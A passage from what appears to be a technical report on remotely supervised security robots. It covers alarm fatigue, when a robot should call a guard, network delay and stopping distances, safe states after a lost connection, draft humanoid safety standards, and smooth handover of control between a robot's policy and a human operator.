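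*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four laboratory experiments, with 256 participants, on how people respond to alarms. Participants did a simulated quality-control job with the help of an alarm, along with other tasks. Depending on the group, between 10% and 90% of the alarms were real. When half or fewer were real and participants had no way to check them, most left a significant number unanswered.

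Both settings in the night-shift example fall in that range. Some people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are real, so if 80% are real, they respond to about 80% of them. A guard who did this with the looser setting would answer 9% of calls, more or less at random, and would miss most of the incidents the robot detected. Even a milder effect could change which setting is better. If guards answer every call from the stricter setting but fewer than 84% of those from the looser one, the stricter setting catches more incidents.

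The cry-wolf effect was much weaker when participants could check whether an alarm was real. This held even when checking took more effort, but the workload from other tasks did make a difference. A security robot can let guards check by sending camera video with its call. A guard who can see from three seconds of video that a balloon caused the alarm has less reason to start ignoring calls, at least on a quiet night.

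It's unclear how strongly any of this applies to professional guards, who may lose their jobs for ignoring an alarm. Even among drivers, the evidence is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* found that participants ignored warnings in both its high-reliability and low-reliability conditions. It also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often despite different rates of false alarms. A company should measure how its own guards respond before it relies on laboratory figures.

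### How long to wait before stepping in

A robot that has stopped moving may need help, or it may be about to free itself. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people can tell which. In the study, 27 people supervised a simulated robot on tracks as it explored tunnels. They all watched the same four recorded runs and could intervene once in each by marking a point for the robot to drive to. The researchers continued the simulation after each intervention to measure how much of the tunnels the robot covered.

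The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the others, typically when the robot stopped or came close to a wall. The five experts gave the robot more time to recover, then pointed it away from the trap if they intervened. The robot covered more ground after experts intervened than after novices did, and novices' help made no significant difference compared with leaving the robot alone. Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experts' 6.8, while the 11 people with intermediate experience rated theirs at 4.2. Only 19 of the 27 participants gave a rating.

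The study had only five experts, and its analysis seems to treat each person's four runs as if four different people had done them, which makes the differences between groups look more certain than they are. The pattern is still plausible, and it is awkward for security companies because a guard with 20 years of experience but no background in robotics would count as a novice in this study. That guard would recognize a forced door but might not be able to tell whether a robot pausing at a corner is in trouble.

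In one of the four runs, the robot chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one, but never got visibly stuck. Only a few participants noticed, and on average the robot did better without human help. A person watching the video can therefore miss the same kind of failure that the robot's software misses, where everything looks normal.

Most participants, especially the novices, said they would prefer the robot to ask for help. Jiang and colleagues didn't test a robot that asked, so this isn't evidence of how well asking works.

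The calling rule explains why waiting helped the experts. If a robot often frees itself, waiting another 20 seconds can greatly lower p, and L barely changes because a stuck robot in an empty corridor does little harm. If someone may be injured, L falls while the robot waits. A stuck robot should therefore try to recover for a short, fixed time before it calls. A robot that may have found an injured person should call at once and gather more evidence while the guard is answering.

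### Door alarms at San Antonio airport

Doors in the secure area of the airport in San Antonio, Texas, set off alarms every day, and federal rules required staff to respond even though many of the alarms were false. In February 2024 the city council voted 7–3 to lease a K5, a wheeled robot made by Knightscope. KSAT reported that the airport would station it near the doors with the most alarms. When an alarm went off, the robot would film the badge of the person who had opened the door, and an employee in the command centre would decide whether that person was allowed to be there.

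According to the San Antonio Report, an employee would supervise the robot at first, and the city could end the contract after as little as 30 days. Knightscope announced in September 2024 that the airport had received its robot (SecurityInfoWatch, *Knightscope deploys security robots at casino and international airport*, 2024).

The airport gave up on the robot after the one-month test. Its spokesperson told 404 Media that the robot had trouble scanning badges, communicating and finding its way around, and that it didn't respond efficiently when a door alarm sounded. The robot's video and audio were also unreliable, according to the Star-Telegram's *Airport's robot failure, sheriff's car crash topped this week's news*. The airport shipped the robot back and refused to pay the $21,000 annual fee. Knightscope's chief executive defended the technology and suggested that customers had used the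 robots outside their recommended scope.

The trouble came after the door alarms, when the robot had to reach the door and send the command centre a readable picture of a badge. Nothing in these reports suggests that the alarms themselves failed. If the robot arrives after the person has walked away, the employee has nothing to decide. The airport hasn't published response times, so it's impossible to tell which step caused the most trouble.

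A humanoid's arms would not have solved any of these problems. Since the airport already knew which doors caused the most alarms, a fixed camera and an intercom at each might have been enough, with no need for a robot to travel there. A mobile robot makes more sense in a building where alarms can come from too many places to equip each one.

### What a call should contain

According to Speed and colleagues, an operator in a security control room has to find the cause of each alarm, work out who needs which information, and send and coordinate responders until a commander arrives. A call to the operator should help with all of this before they touch the robot's controls.

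The call to the operator should start with the location, in words a responder can use. "Third floor, east corridor, outside room 312" is more useful over a radio than a dot on the robot's map. The guard also needs to know which way the camera is facing, particularly if someone is about to walk into the area.

The call should include live video and a recording of the seconds before the trigger. The live video may show a man lying on the floor, while the recording shows whether he fell or lay down. Speed and colleagues recommend displaying the age of information prominently, and both videos should clearly show when they were filmed. Otherwise, a guard on a slow connection may answer a question about a scene that has already changed.

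The reason given for the call should separate the robot's measurements from its software's conclusions. With "Warm shape on the floor, not moving for 40 seconds, possibly a person", the guard can make an independent judgement. With "Sleeping person", the guard is more likely to accept the software's guess, and "anomaly detected" gives them almost no information. If a door contact or a person on site triggered the call, the guard should see that too, so they know the alarm came from a source other than the robot's own software.

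The call should also state what kind of help the robot needs. The participants who typed instructions when the robot needed them to control its arm might have saved time if the request had specified direct control. The robot could ask the guard whether the shape in the corridor is a person and offer a button that moves the robot closer.

The guard needs to know what the robot is doing while it waits and what it will do if nobody answers. The wait can be long if several robots call at once. In the rubbish-collection experiment, the planner paused when it asked for help, which is fine in a mock home but could be dangerous in a building during an incident. A robot that has found an injured person should stay there, keep filming and tell them through its loudspeaker that it has called a guard. If it has found an intruder, it should keep its distance and leave the person a way out. A robot that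 has stopped in front of a fire exit should move aside before it waits, if it still can.

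## Network delay, lost connections and safe stopping

Network delay limits how fast a directly controlled robot can safely move, because the guard sees the building as it was a moment ago and the robot copies their movements a moment later. The robot also needs a plan for when the connection fails.

### From the camera to the joints

Suppose the collapsed cleaner rolls over while a guard is controlling the robot's arms. If the camera records 30 frames per second, it takes its next picture up to 33 milliseconds (ms) later. The robot compresses the picture and sends it by radio to the building's network, which carries it to the security operations centre. A computer there usually holds each picture briefly before the headset displays it, so that pictures arriving at uneven intervals still play smoothly.

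To send the guard's response back to the robot, the headset and hand controllers measure the guard's movements, and software converts them into movements that suit the robot's body. When the command reaches the robot, its software smooths out hand tremors, checks the command against the safety limits and drives the motors. Encryption, which keeps strangers off the connection, adds a little time at both ends.

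The figures below are invented, but they add up to a plausible round trip.

| Stage | Delay |
|---|---|
| Camera and video compression | 60 ms |
| Network, robot to guard | 50 ms |
| Holding and displaying the picture | 70 ms |
| Measuring and converting the guard's movement | 30 ms |
| Network, guard to robot | 50 ms |
| Smoothing, safety checks and joint movement | 140 ms |
| **Round trip** | **400 ms** |

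The network accounts for only a quarter of this total, so even a perfect connection would leave a delay of 300 ms. The Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026), in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, found that some smoothing filters took less than 0.01 ms to compute but made the robot's movement lag by more than 200 ms. These filters blend each new position with earlier ones, so their output lags behind the guard's hand. The team also points out that when several body parts have to move together, the slowest one sets the delay, so a faster arm doesn't help if the waist or gripper is slower.

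The joints can add a lag of their own. *ExtremControl* (2026), which presents a control system for the Unitree G1 humanoid, traces much of the delay in earlier systems to controllers that pull each joint towards a target position like a damped spring. The damping resists all movement, including the movement the operator wants. For slow movements, the lag is roughly

lag ≈ 2(1 − η)/ω

where ω measures how quickly the spring responds and η is the share of the target's speed that the controller takes into account. With ω at 10 radians per second, the lag is 0.2 seconds if the controller ignores the target's speed (η = 0) and 0.02 seconds if η is 0.9. The learned policy can make up for some of this lag, so the actual saving was about 70 ms.

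### How far the robot travels before it stops

Delay is easiest to judge as a distance. If a robot moves at speed v and brakes evenly, the distance it covers after a hazard appears is

distance = v × (round-trip delay + reaction time) + ½ × v × braking time

Suppose the robot is walking down a corridor at 1 metre per second under direct control when someone steps out of a doorway. With a round-trip delay of 0.4 seconds and a guard who takes 0.7 seconds to react, the robot covers 1.1 metres before it starts to brake. Braking takes another 0.5 seconds and 0.25 metres, so it stops after about 1.35 metres.

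On a poor connection with a round-trip delay of 1.2 seconds, the stopping distance grows to 2.15 metres. If the video also freezes for a second just as the person appears, it grows to 3.15 metres. To stop within the original 1.35 metres with the 1.2-second delay, the robot would have to slow to about 0.65 metres per second, and it would have to go slower still to allow for a freeze.

If the robot detects the person with its own sensors and brakes within 0.1 seconds, it stops after 0.35 metres, however bad the connection is. Collision avoidance therefore has to run on the robot. The guard's stop command is still useful for hazards the sensors may miss, such as a wet floor.

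### Why an uneven connection is harder to work with

People can adapt to a steady delay. A guard who knows that the robot's hand is always 0.4 seconds behind can move it a short way, wait for the picture to catch up and move again. If the delay jumps between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds, the guard can't tell whether the hand has stopped or the picture is late.

Gaps in the command stream also make the robot jerk. If the guard's hand is moving at 20 centimetres per second and the commands stop for 0.3 seconds, the next command's target position is 6 centimetres away. Without a speed limit, the robot lunges towards it. Carrying out every late command in order would avoid the lunge, but the robot would fall further behind. *Teleopit* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a headset-based system for the G1, keeps only the newest command, which prevents a backlog but makes a speed limit more important.

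Another remedy is to turn an uneven delay into a longer, steady one. If pictures take between 50 and 250 ms to arrive, the computer can show each one exactly 250 ms after the robot sent it. This works for small variations, but waiting for a picture that is two seconds late would make direct control useless.

Zhang, Roodabeh and Alemzadeh (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effects of Network Quality of Service*, tested several kinds of bad connection on a simulated surgical robot. Fifteen engineering students used it to move pegs between poles. On a good connection, a transfer took 22 seconds on average. When the researchers removed 30% of the commands in short bursts, the time rose to 27 seconds. When they removed the same share in complete outages of up to a second, it rose to 47 seconds, and the students made 67 recoverable errors, such as collisions and dropped pegs, instead of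 27. When every command arrived but with an average delay of 300 ms, a transfer took 34 seconds.

A harsher setting had outages of up to two seconds and removed half the commands. The students were slower still, at 64 seconds, but made only 37 errors, perhaps because the short outages were harder to predict. Some also made small movements to check whether the connection had returned, which would be unsafe with a robot hand near someone's face. A guard's display should therefore show whether the connection is working. The video in this experiment was always perfect, so a real outage, which usually interrupts both video and commands, would probably be worse.

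Small variations in delay may do little harm. *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (2026) describes a test with a robot that steers instruments through blood vessels. Participants reached the target in 30 of 32 attempts at each of two steady one-way delays, 15 ms and 300 ms. Adding variation to a 200 ms delay raised the number of failures from two to four, but participants were faster on average with the largest variation, 80 ms, than with almost none. Outages are the bigger concern for a security company, and they may not show up at all in an average delay figure.

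### Delays reported for cars and humanoids

The best public figures on delay in working services come from driverless cars. In 2026 the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected one-way delays between vehicles and remote staff. Waymo reported 150 ms for agents in the United States and 250 ms for those overseas, and Nuro reported 200 ms. Motional's data took 300 ms to reach the agent and 80 ms to travel back, so doubling a one-way delay can give the wrong round-trip time. May Mobility's delay was usually 100 to 140 ms, with a worst case of 500 ms, and Zoox's worst case was 333 ms.

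Delay matters most for Tesla, the only one of the seven companies whose staff can drive the car directly, but Tesla gave no figure for it. There is no federal limit on delay. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, but found no equivalent threshold for remote advice.

A self-driving car that only receives advice from a remote operator can tolerate more delay than a humanoid whose arms a guard is moving. The car's software keeps braking and steering while it waits, and the answer to a question about a closed road rarely changes within half a second. If the operator drives the car directly, which machine can tolerate more delay depends on how fast each one moves and how precise it must be. In 250 ms, a car at 50 km/h travels 3.5 metres, while a robot walking at 1 metre per second travels 25 centimetres. The robot's hand moves even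 more slowly, but it may have to press a button 2 centimetres wide, so a small error can make it miss.

A walking robot also has to keep correcting its balance, unlike a car, which stays upright when its software does nothing. Teleopit's policy updates the body's movement 50 times a second, or about 20 times during a 400 ms round trip, which is far too often for a guard to make these updates remotely.

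Laboratory measurements of delay in humanoids usually cover only the time between the operator's movement and the robot's, leaving out the time video takes to reach the operator. *ExtremControl* estimates this delay from published videos of other systems, at about 180 to 450 ms for most and more than 700 ms for one. Its own system took 54 ms with a wired motion-capture setup and 64 ms with a wireless headset. Wu and colleagues measured about 100 ms for the body to respond over Wi-Fi and another 100 ms for video to reach the headset, which suggests a round trip of around 200 ms. A guard in another city would face additional delay as signals travel between the two buildings.

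The effect of delay depends on the task. When *ExtremControl* raised the delay from about 50 to 200 ms, the share of ping-pong balls the robot returned fell from 80% to 20%, but the time it took to stack cubes rose by only a third, from 7.6 to 10.1 seconds. Each task had only 10 trials. A guard's work is much more like stacking cubes than playing ping-pong.

Small targets are harder to reach when the connection is delayed. In a simulation by the Maniformer team, operators took about 13 seconds to bring a robot's hand to a 2-centimetre target with almost no delay. Adding 200 ms of delay doubled the time to 26 seconds, and adding 800 ms raised it to 62 seconds. Reducing the delay below about 100 ms brought little further benefit.

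Delay affects steering over a similar range. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 10 people drive a simulated robot with a joystick. Speed and accuracy first dropped significantly when the delay rose from 200 to 300 ms. Their brain activity had already changed between 100 and 200 ms in ways associated with a higher mental workload, so a guard may be working harder before the robot's path is visibly affected.

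A short delay doesn't guarantee a useful robot, however. *Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a small humanoid moved only two of six blocks correctly in 10 minutes. Its delay was 220 ms, close to the longest tested in *ExtremControl*, but most of its trouble probably had causes other than the delay.

### What to do as the connection gets worse

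The robot has to choose its own response to a failing connection because the guard's instructions may not arrive. Each command should carry the time of the picture the guard was looking at, so the robot can work out how old the guard's information is and reject a command based on a scene that has changed. May Mobility's letter to Markey describes controls that prevent its system from carrying out expired instructions.

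The thresholds in this table are starting points for testing. The first is near the delay at which Chen and colleagues' drivers got worse.

| State of the connection | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Round trip under 0.3 seconds, few gaps | Allows direct control at normal speed |
| Round trip of 0.3 to 0.6 seconds | Slows down and keeps a wider distance from people |
| Round trip over 0.6 seconds, or repeated gaps | Accepts only remote commands, such as "back away from the door" |
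| No fresh command for 0.5 seconds during direct control | Stops walking, then finishes or abandons the arm movement |
| No contact for 10 seconds | Goes into a safe state that suits its location |

If the connection hovers around a threshold, the robot could repeatedly restrict and restore control. To prevent this, it should restrict control at once but restore it only after the connection has been good for several seconds. *TEAR* (Zhang, Liu and Li, 2026) uses a similar method to switch a robot arm between an operator and a policy. Its software uses one threshold to trigger a switch and another to get ready for the next one, and it enforces a pause between switches.

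Many systems respond to a lost connection by holding the last command. If that command was a hand position, the hand stops there, but if it was a walking speed, the robot keeps walking unless the software replaces the speed with zero. Even a stationary hand can do harm if it is pressing on something. When operators opened a door in the Maniformer team's tests, the force peaked at 120 newtons (roughly the weight of 12 kilograms) with a stiff arm and at 35 newtons with one that gave way on contact. When the connection is lost, the arm should therefore become less stiff as well as stop moving.

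### Finishing the movement without the guard

Some robots can continue a task alone after losing their connection. In *Prompt2Auto* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), an operator used a remote-controlled robot arm to draw a treble clef on a whiteboard, and the arm's software learned the shape from this single example. The operator then began a second treble clef beside it, and the researchers deliberately cut the connection partway through. The arm completed the drawing, adjusting for the new size and angle.

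The software used a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that predicts a value and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. It predicted each step of the drawing from the latest steps, then used that prediction to predict the next step. Yang and colleagues show that the arm can do this but give no success rate for the interrupted drawings. They expect difficulties with tasks that involve a lot of contact or sudden impacts.

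In a security incident, unlike at a whiteboard, people move and the guard may change their mind. The method predicts the rest of a movement from its beginning and has no information about someone stepping in the way. If the guard was reaching towards a visitor and meant to stop short, the robot could hit the visitor by completing the reach. An intruder could also exploit this by jamming the signal just after the guard starts to open a door, so that the robot finishes opening it.

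When the connection fails, having the robot wait can work better than having it continue on its own. *TEAR* repeatedly degraded the connection to a robot arm while it put toy ducks on a plate, and at the worst level no commands got through. An operator who had control throughout succeeded in all 10 trials, in 28 seconds on average, even though the arm held still whenever commands stopped arriving. The robot's autonomous policy alone succeeded in 5 trials. Switching between the operator and the policy succeeded in 9 but took 64 seconds, and someone had to switch control manually in two of the trials. Switching reduced the operator's share of the work to 27%, but that matters little during an emergency.

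A sensible rule would let the robot finish a movement only if it is short, makes the scene safer and leaves the robot able to check the result. The robot could finish lowering a heavy object to the floor or withdrawing a hand from a doorway, but not unlocking a door or reaching for a person. In the last two cases, it should stop, make its arm less stiff and back away if there is room.

### Standing, kneeling or sitting

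Cutting the power is a simple way to stop a wheeled robot with a stable base, because the motors stop, the brakes engage and the robot stays upright. A walking robot needs its motors to hold its knees and ankles in position. Without power its legs fold, and a machine as heavy as EVE, at 89 kilograms, could fall on the person it was helping. Some wheeled robots have the same problem because they need power to balance. A buyer should check how any robot with a two-wheeled base behaves when the power goes off.

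An emergency stop for a walking robot has to end the dangerous movement first while keeping balance control running. The robot can cut its power once it reaches a position it can hold without its motors.

Standing still is the quickest option. It keeps the cameras high and lets the robot step aside for a stretcher or start work again as soon as the connection returns. But standing uses battery power, and a shove or a motor fault can still make the robot fall. Standing suits a short interruption in an open space with nobody nearby.

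Kneeling lowers the robot's center of mass, so a fall would do less damage. The robot can usually stand up quickly from a kneel, but kneeling takes a few seconds and needs clear floor in front of the robot. Whether a kneeling robot stays upright without power depends on its joints and the shape of its legs, so the maker has to test this with the power off.

Sitting on the floor, ideally against a wall, is the best choice for a long interruption or a low battery, because a well-designed robot can switch its motors off while seated. However, a seated robot blocks more of the floor, sees less and is easy to trip over in the dark. It should keep a light on and must never sit in an escape route.

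Wu and colleagues showed a G1 kneeling, sitting and standing back up while it copied an operator. A security robot that lost its connection would have to do this by itself, on carpet or a wet floor and possibly with something in its hands. Driverless cars typically pull over when they lose contact. Markey's office points out that this assumes the car can get to the side of the road without help. Safe stopping for a robot similarly assumes it can reach a safe state without help.

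### Safety standards for robots that balance

The main standards for industrial machines weren't written for robots that fall over without power. MTA's *ISO NP 25785-1*, a 2025 proposal for a new standard, explains that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes such robots and the standard for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* also reports that existing standards don't cover humanoid safety.

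ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is developing ISO 25785-1 to fill the gap. The draft covers industrial mobile robots, with legs or wheels, that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". ISO intends it to cover all significant hazards from the robot itself and plans a second part on how companies use such robots. The draft's public summary doesn't mention lost connections or particular safe states.

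Two limits on the draft's scope matter for security work. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it covers a locked warehouse but not a shopping centre. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction are "solely under control of a driver or an operator". A robot that patrols alone and occasionally hands control to a guard seems to fall within scope, but one that a guard always steers would not.

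The standard was still some way from publication in 2026. ISO listed it as a working draft in June 2025, and by mid-2026 it had become a committee draft, which national standards bodies review. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by the robot component supplier Novanta, gives a three-year timeline starting in July 2025, which would mean completion in about mid-2028. DIN, the German standards institute, began a project in March 2026 to adopt it as a European and German standard. Until the standard is published, companies can claim compliance only with a draft.

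The ISO (2025) standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218-1, doesn't apply where the public has access, so robots in public places need a different standard. ISO 25785-1 refers makers of non-industrial robots to standards such as ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots and is under revision. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the proposed revision covers hazard identification and risk assessment but contains no limits or test methods. Another ISO standard, with requirements common to service and industrial robots, is still a working draft.

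China may move faster. Zhou and Zhang (2026) report for the news agency Xinhua, in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, that the industry ministry announced a consultation on 2 December 2026 about plans for mandatory national humanoid standards, including electrical and mechanical safety standards. The ministry had already proposed at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The December consultation is about whether to write the mandatory standards, so it gives designers no limits to work to yet.

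Until a suitable standard exists, a buyer can ask the maker to show what the robot does when it loses its connection. The maker could disconnect the robot while it walks, while it holds a door and while it stands beside a dummy on the floor. Each test should continue until the robot reaches its safe state, because it may be most likely to fall while lowering itself.

### When the incident takes out the network

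A fire can burn through a cable, a power cut can switch off the Wi-Fi, and an intruder can jam the radio signals. A robot that depends on a guard is therefore most likely to lose contact with the guard when it needs help. A second connection through the mobile network helps if the same problem doesn't disable it too. It may survive a power cut in the building, unless it relies on indoor equipment that uses the same electricity supply as the Wi-Fi. A jammer can block both connections at once.

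The robot also needs to store instructions on board for each kind of emergency. If the fire alarm is sounding, it should leave the escape route, stay out of lifts and smoke, and let fire doors close. If it can't get away, it should sit against a wall where firefighters can see it. In a power cut, electric locks may open or stay shut depending on their design, so the instructions shouldn't rely on the robot being able to return to its charger.

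Jamming is harder to handle because the robot can't easily distinguish it from a broken router. If the robot loses contact while it is with an intruder or an injured person, it can follow the same rules as when it is waiting for a guard to answer a call. If it has filmed an intruder, it could afterwards walk back to the last place where it had a signal and send the recording. It should tell an injured person that it has lost contact and keep trying to reach the guard or the emergency services.

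The security operations centre has to detect a lost connection on its own. A frozen picture of an empty corridor looks the same as a live one, so the robot should send a short signal every second, and the guard's screen should show a warning when several are missing. If the robot measures signal strength on its normal patrols, the centre will know where dropouts are common, such as the basement stairs, and where they are suspicious, such as the lobby. An unexpected dropout should count as an alarm, and if the connection doesn't return within about a minute, someone has to go to the building.

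## Transferring control to the operator and back

Even on a good connection, a robot can drop what it is holding or hit someone in the first second of a takeover, because the guard's arms are rarely in the same position as the robot's. The guard also has to understand a scene they weren't watching, which can take far longer than switching control.

### A takeover step by step

Suppose someone has left a shoe in a door and the robot has failed to pick it up. The robot is leaning forward, holding the door open with its left hand, and its right hand is near the floor. A guard answers the call and chooses direct control. The takeover has seven steps.

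1. The robot stops sending the policy's commands to its joints. Otherwise the policy may reach for the shoe again while the guard is trying to pull the hand back.
2. The robot holds a stable posture. Its balance control keeps running and its left hand keeps pressing on the door. If everything simply stopped, the robot could fall or let the door swing shut.
3. The guard watches the live video and a recording of the last 10 or 20 seconds. Without the recording, they may repeat the attempt that has just failed, or miss that someone has walked behind the robot.
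4. The system matches the guard's pose to the robot's. If it doesn't, the arms jump to wherever the guard's arms happen to be.
5. The guard confirms with a deliberate action, such as holding down a trigger or a pedal. Without this step, the robot could copy the guard's hands as they adjust the headset.
6. The robot passes control of its whole body at once and sends a confirmation to the guard's display. If only the arms change over, the policy could walk the robot away from the door while the guard is using its hands.
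7. The guard's commands take full effect gradually, over a second or two. Without this ramp, any remaining difference between the two poses becomes a sudden movement.

A guard who sees the robot about to hurt someone has no time to go through seven steps. They need a stop button that works immediately and without a headset. Once the robot is still, they can decide whether to take over.

### Why the arm would jump

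The simplest way to control a robot's arm is absolute mapping, in which the robot copies the guard's joint angles. Suppose that at takeover the robot's elbow is bent by 90° and the guard's by 30°. The first command is 30°, so the robot's elbow straightens by 60°. If its hand is 40 centimetres from its elbow, the hand swings through an arc of about 42 centimetres, although the guard hasn't moved. A speed limit would slow the swing, but the hand would end up in the same place.

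Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, avoid this jump in WHIRL, a training system for a 16-joint robot hand on a single arm. The operator wears a glove and presses a foot pedal to take over. From then on, the robot's hand copies only how far the operator's hand has moved since the takeover:

commanded pose = robot's pose at takeover + (operator's present pose − operator's pose at takeover)

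In symbols, this is

q_cmd(t) = q_robot(t₀) + [R(g(t)) − R(g(t₀))]

where t₀ is the moment of takeover, g is the glove reading and R converts that reading into angles for the robot's joints. The conversion is necessary because human and robot hands have different proportions and joints.

For the elbow in the example, the first command is 90° + (30° − 30°) = 90°, so the robot's arm stays where it is. If the guard then bends their elbow to 40°, the command becomes 90° + (40° − 30°) = 100°, and the robot's elbow also bends by 10°.

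However, the original 60° difference remains and limits how far the guard can move the robot's arm. When the guard's arm is straight, the command is 90° + (0° − 30°) = 60°, so the robot's elbow stays well bent. When the guard bends their elbow to 140°, the command is 200°, which no ordinary elbow can reach. The guard needs a way to pause control, move their own arm and then resume.

In *Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed the controls of two full-size humanoids so that each arm follows the operator's hand controller only while the operator holds down a trigger. When the operator releases the trigger, the arm stays still, so they can move their hand to a more comfortable position before continuing. One arm can also keep holding a door while the other works. Users typically needed less than 10 minutes of practice before they could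 do long tasks smoothly. However, they controlled the robot from the start of each task to demonstrate it, which is easier than taking over from a policy that is about to fail.

### How well pose matching works

Yin and colleagues tested how well their robot learned from takeovers, but their results don't isolate the effect of the formula. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides better measurements. Its robot has two arms and two hands with 21 joints each, and its two operators wore gloves. In each trial, the robot gripped either a drill or a bread clip, and the operator took over from the policy three times.

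With absolute mapping, the takeovers often made the robot drop the object or release the drill's trigger. For the bread clip, a formula of the same form as WHIRL's reduced the average jump in the hand's commands by 86%. Li and colleagues' method reduced it by 99.8%, and the robot kept a stable grip in nearly all takeovers.

In theory, the simple formula leaves no jump. One possible reason that some jump remains is that a held object keeps the gripping hand from quite reaching the position the policy commands. The difference between the commanded and actual positions produces the grip force, so the grip loosens if the first command after takeover equals the hand's measured position. A robot that is holding a door should therefore start from its last commanded pose.

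Li and colleagues' method tracks how the fingertips move relative to the wrist and thumb, instead of treating each joint separately. When the operator pinches, it brings the robot's thumb and finger together, even if their starting positions differed. It also penalises poses in which the fingers would collide.

This matters once the operator has to use the hand. In a second test, operators who were already in control moved small parts, with 10 trials for each method.

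| Method | Average time | Failed grasps in 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute mapping | 52.9 s | 8 |
| Formula of the same form as WHIRL's | 56.7 s | 9 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 42.8 s | 1 |

The simple formula made the takeover smoother but afterwards worked no better than absolute mapping. Yin and colleagues' version has a separate correction for the thumb, so it might have done better in this test. Absolute mapping succeeded at pressing the drill's trigger in 10 of 10 attempts, compared with 8 of 10 for each of the other two methods, but that difference could easily be chance.

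The simple formula is probably good enough when a guard uses the robot's whole hand, as in pushing a door or picking up a shoe. Turning a key would need something closer to Li and colleagues' method.

### XPENG's takeovers and the adaptation stage

The results so far come from robot hands and arms. *ROVE* (2026), from the robotics division of the Chinese carmaker XPENG and three universities, describes takeovers of a complete humanoid. The researchers collected corrections to train the robot's policy while it put bread into a toaster and wiped a whiteboard.

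Each takeover involved two people. A supervisor watched for signs of failure and paused the policy. The operator, in a headset and motion-capture equipment, copied the robot's posture as closely as possible with their body and hands. When the operator was ready, the supervisor gave them control, and a filter smoothed out any remaining difference in the joint angles.

The supervisor is useful because the operator is busy copying the robot's pose. A security operations centre may have only one guard free at night, so software would have to do part of the supervisor's job. It could show the robot's pose as an outline in the headset and enable the switch only when the guard's pose is close enough to it. WHIRL's formula could then remove the remaining mismatch, which would be small enough that the guard would rarely run out of reach.

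Even XPENG's highly skilled operators didn't make progress immediately after taking over. Some pulled the robot's hand back, some carried on from a position that was about to fail, and some spent time getting used to the robot's posture. *ROVE* treats this adaptation stage as over once the operator starts to make sustained progress. A policy trained to imitate everything the operators did, including their hesitation, often behaved hesitantly too.

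*ROVE* doesn't report how long the stage lasted, and the researchers cut the pause before the switch out of their recordings. Cars give a rough comparison. In a paper on vehicle safety, Schwarz cites data showing that drivers who had been relying on a highly automated car may need about 15 seconds to take back control, and up to 40 seconds before the car is fully stable. A humanoid's operator could need more or less time, since those drivers had a familiar steering wheel but also had to control a moving vehicle.

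Humanoids are harder to take over than robot arms. An operator can often smoothly correct an arm that has a simple gripper by using a handheld device, but on a humanoid they have to coordinate two arms, many fingers and a waist. Human poses don't convert perfectly to robot poses, and the robot's joints may reach their limits before the operator's do. The operator also gets little or no sense of touch, so they can't feel whether the robot's hand is resting on a table or pressing hard against it. Walking while handling objects would make all of this more difficult, and XPENG's tests didn't combine the two.

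In an occupied building, the robot should keep its speed and force low during the adaptation stage. The guard could begin with a small, harmless movement, such as raising the robot's free hand, to check that it responds as expected.

### Controls that follow the robot

Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, avoid most of the mismatch by moving the controls instead of the operator. The operator uses small motorised arms with the same joint layout as the robot's arms. While the policy runs, motors keep these arms in the pose it commands, so they are already in position when the operator takes hold. The operator takes over by touching a grip. The parts for a pair cost about $2,500.

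This works well for one model of robot, but a security operations centre with several models would need a matching pair for each. A headset and hand controllers can work with all of them.

Ai and colleagues' main robot, the R1 Pro, has two arms and a torso on a wheeled base. Touching either grip gives the operator control of the whole robot. In four household tasks, the base accounted for an average of 34% of the body-part movements that the researchers counted during corrections, which supports handing over the whole robot rather than only the arms.

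On the R1 Pro, the commands change steadily from the policy's to the operator's over 2 seconds. After t seconds, the robot follows

command = (1 − t/2) × policy's command + (t/2) × operator's command

Half a second into the ramp, the operator's command counts for only a quarter of the total. Suppose a policy is walking a humanoid down a corridor at 1 metre per second when a guard takes over and commands it to stop. If the policy keeps commanding the same speed, the robot travels another metre before the ramp ends. The R1 Pro's base has a top forward speed of 0.3 metres per second, so it would travel at most 30 centimetres.

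Blending can also produce a movement that is worse than either command. If the policy is steering left around a box and the guard steers right, averaging the two commands sends the robot straight into the box. Pausing the policy first prevents this, because the ramp then starts with the robot stationary. A command to stop should skip the ramp.

The ramp doesn't remove a mismatch in pose either. With the 60° elbow difference from earlier, the robot's hand would still swing 42 centimetres over two seconds and could hit someone.

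On a second robot, a single Franka arm, the operator takes control immediately. The software discards any pending plan from the policy when the operator takes over and again when they let go. The policy plans several movements ahead as joint positions, so an old plan would otherwise move the arm back towards where it was before the takeover.

As Ai and colleagues retrained their policies over four rounds, the time operators spent in control per attempt fell by an average of 72% across eight tasks. This shows how much the policies improved, but it is weak evidence of whether the takeovers were smooth or whether a ramp should last two seconds.

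### Full takeover or shared control

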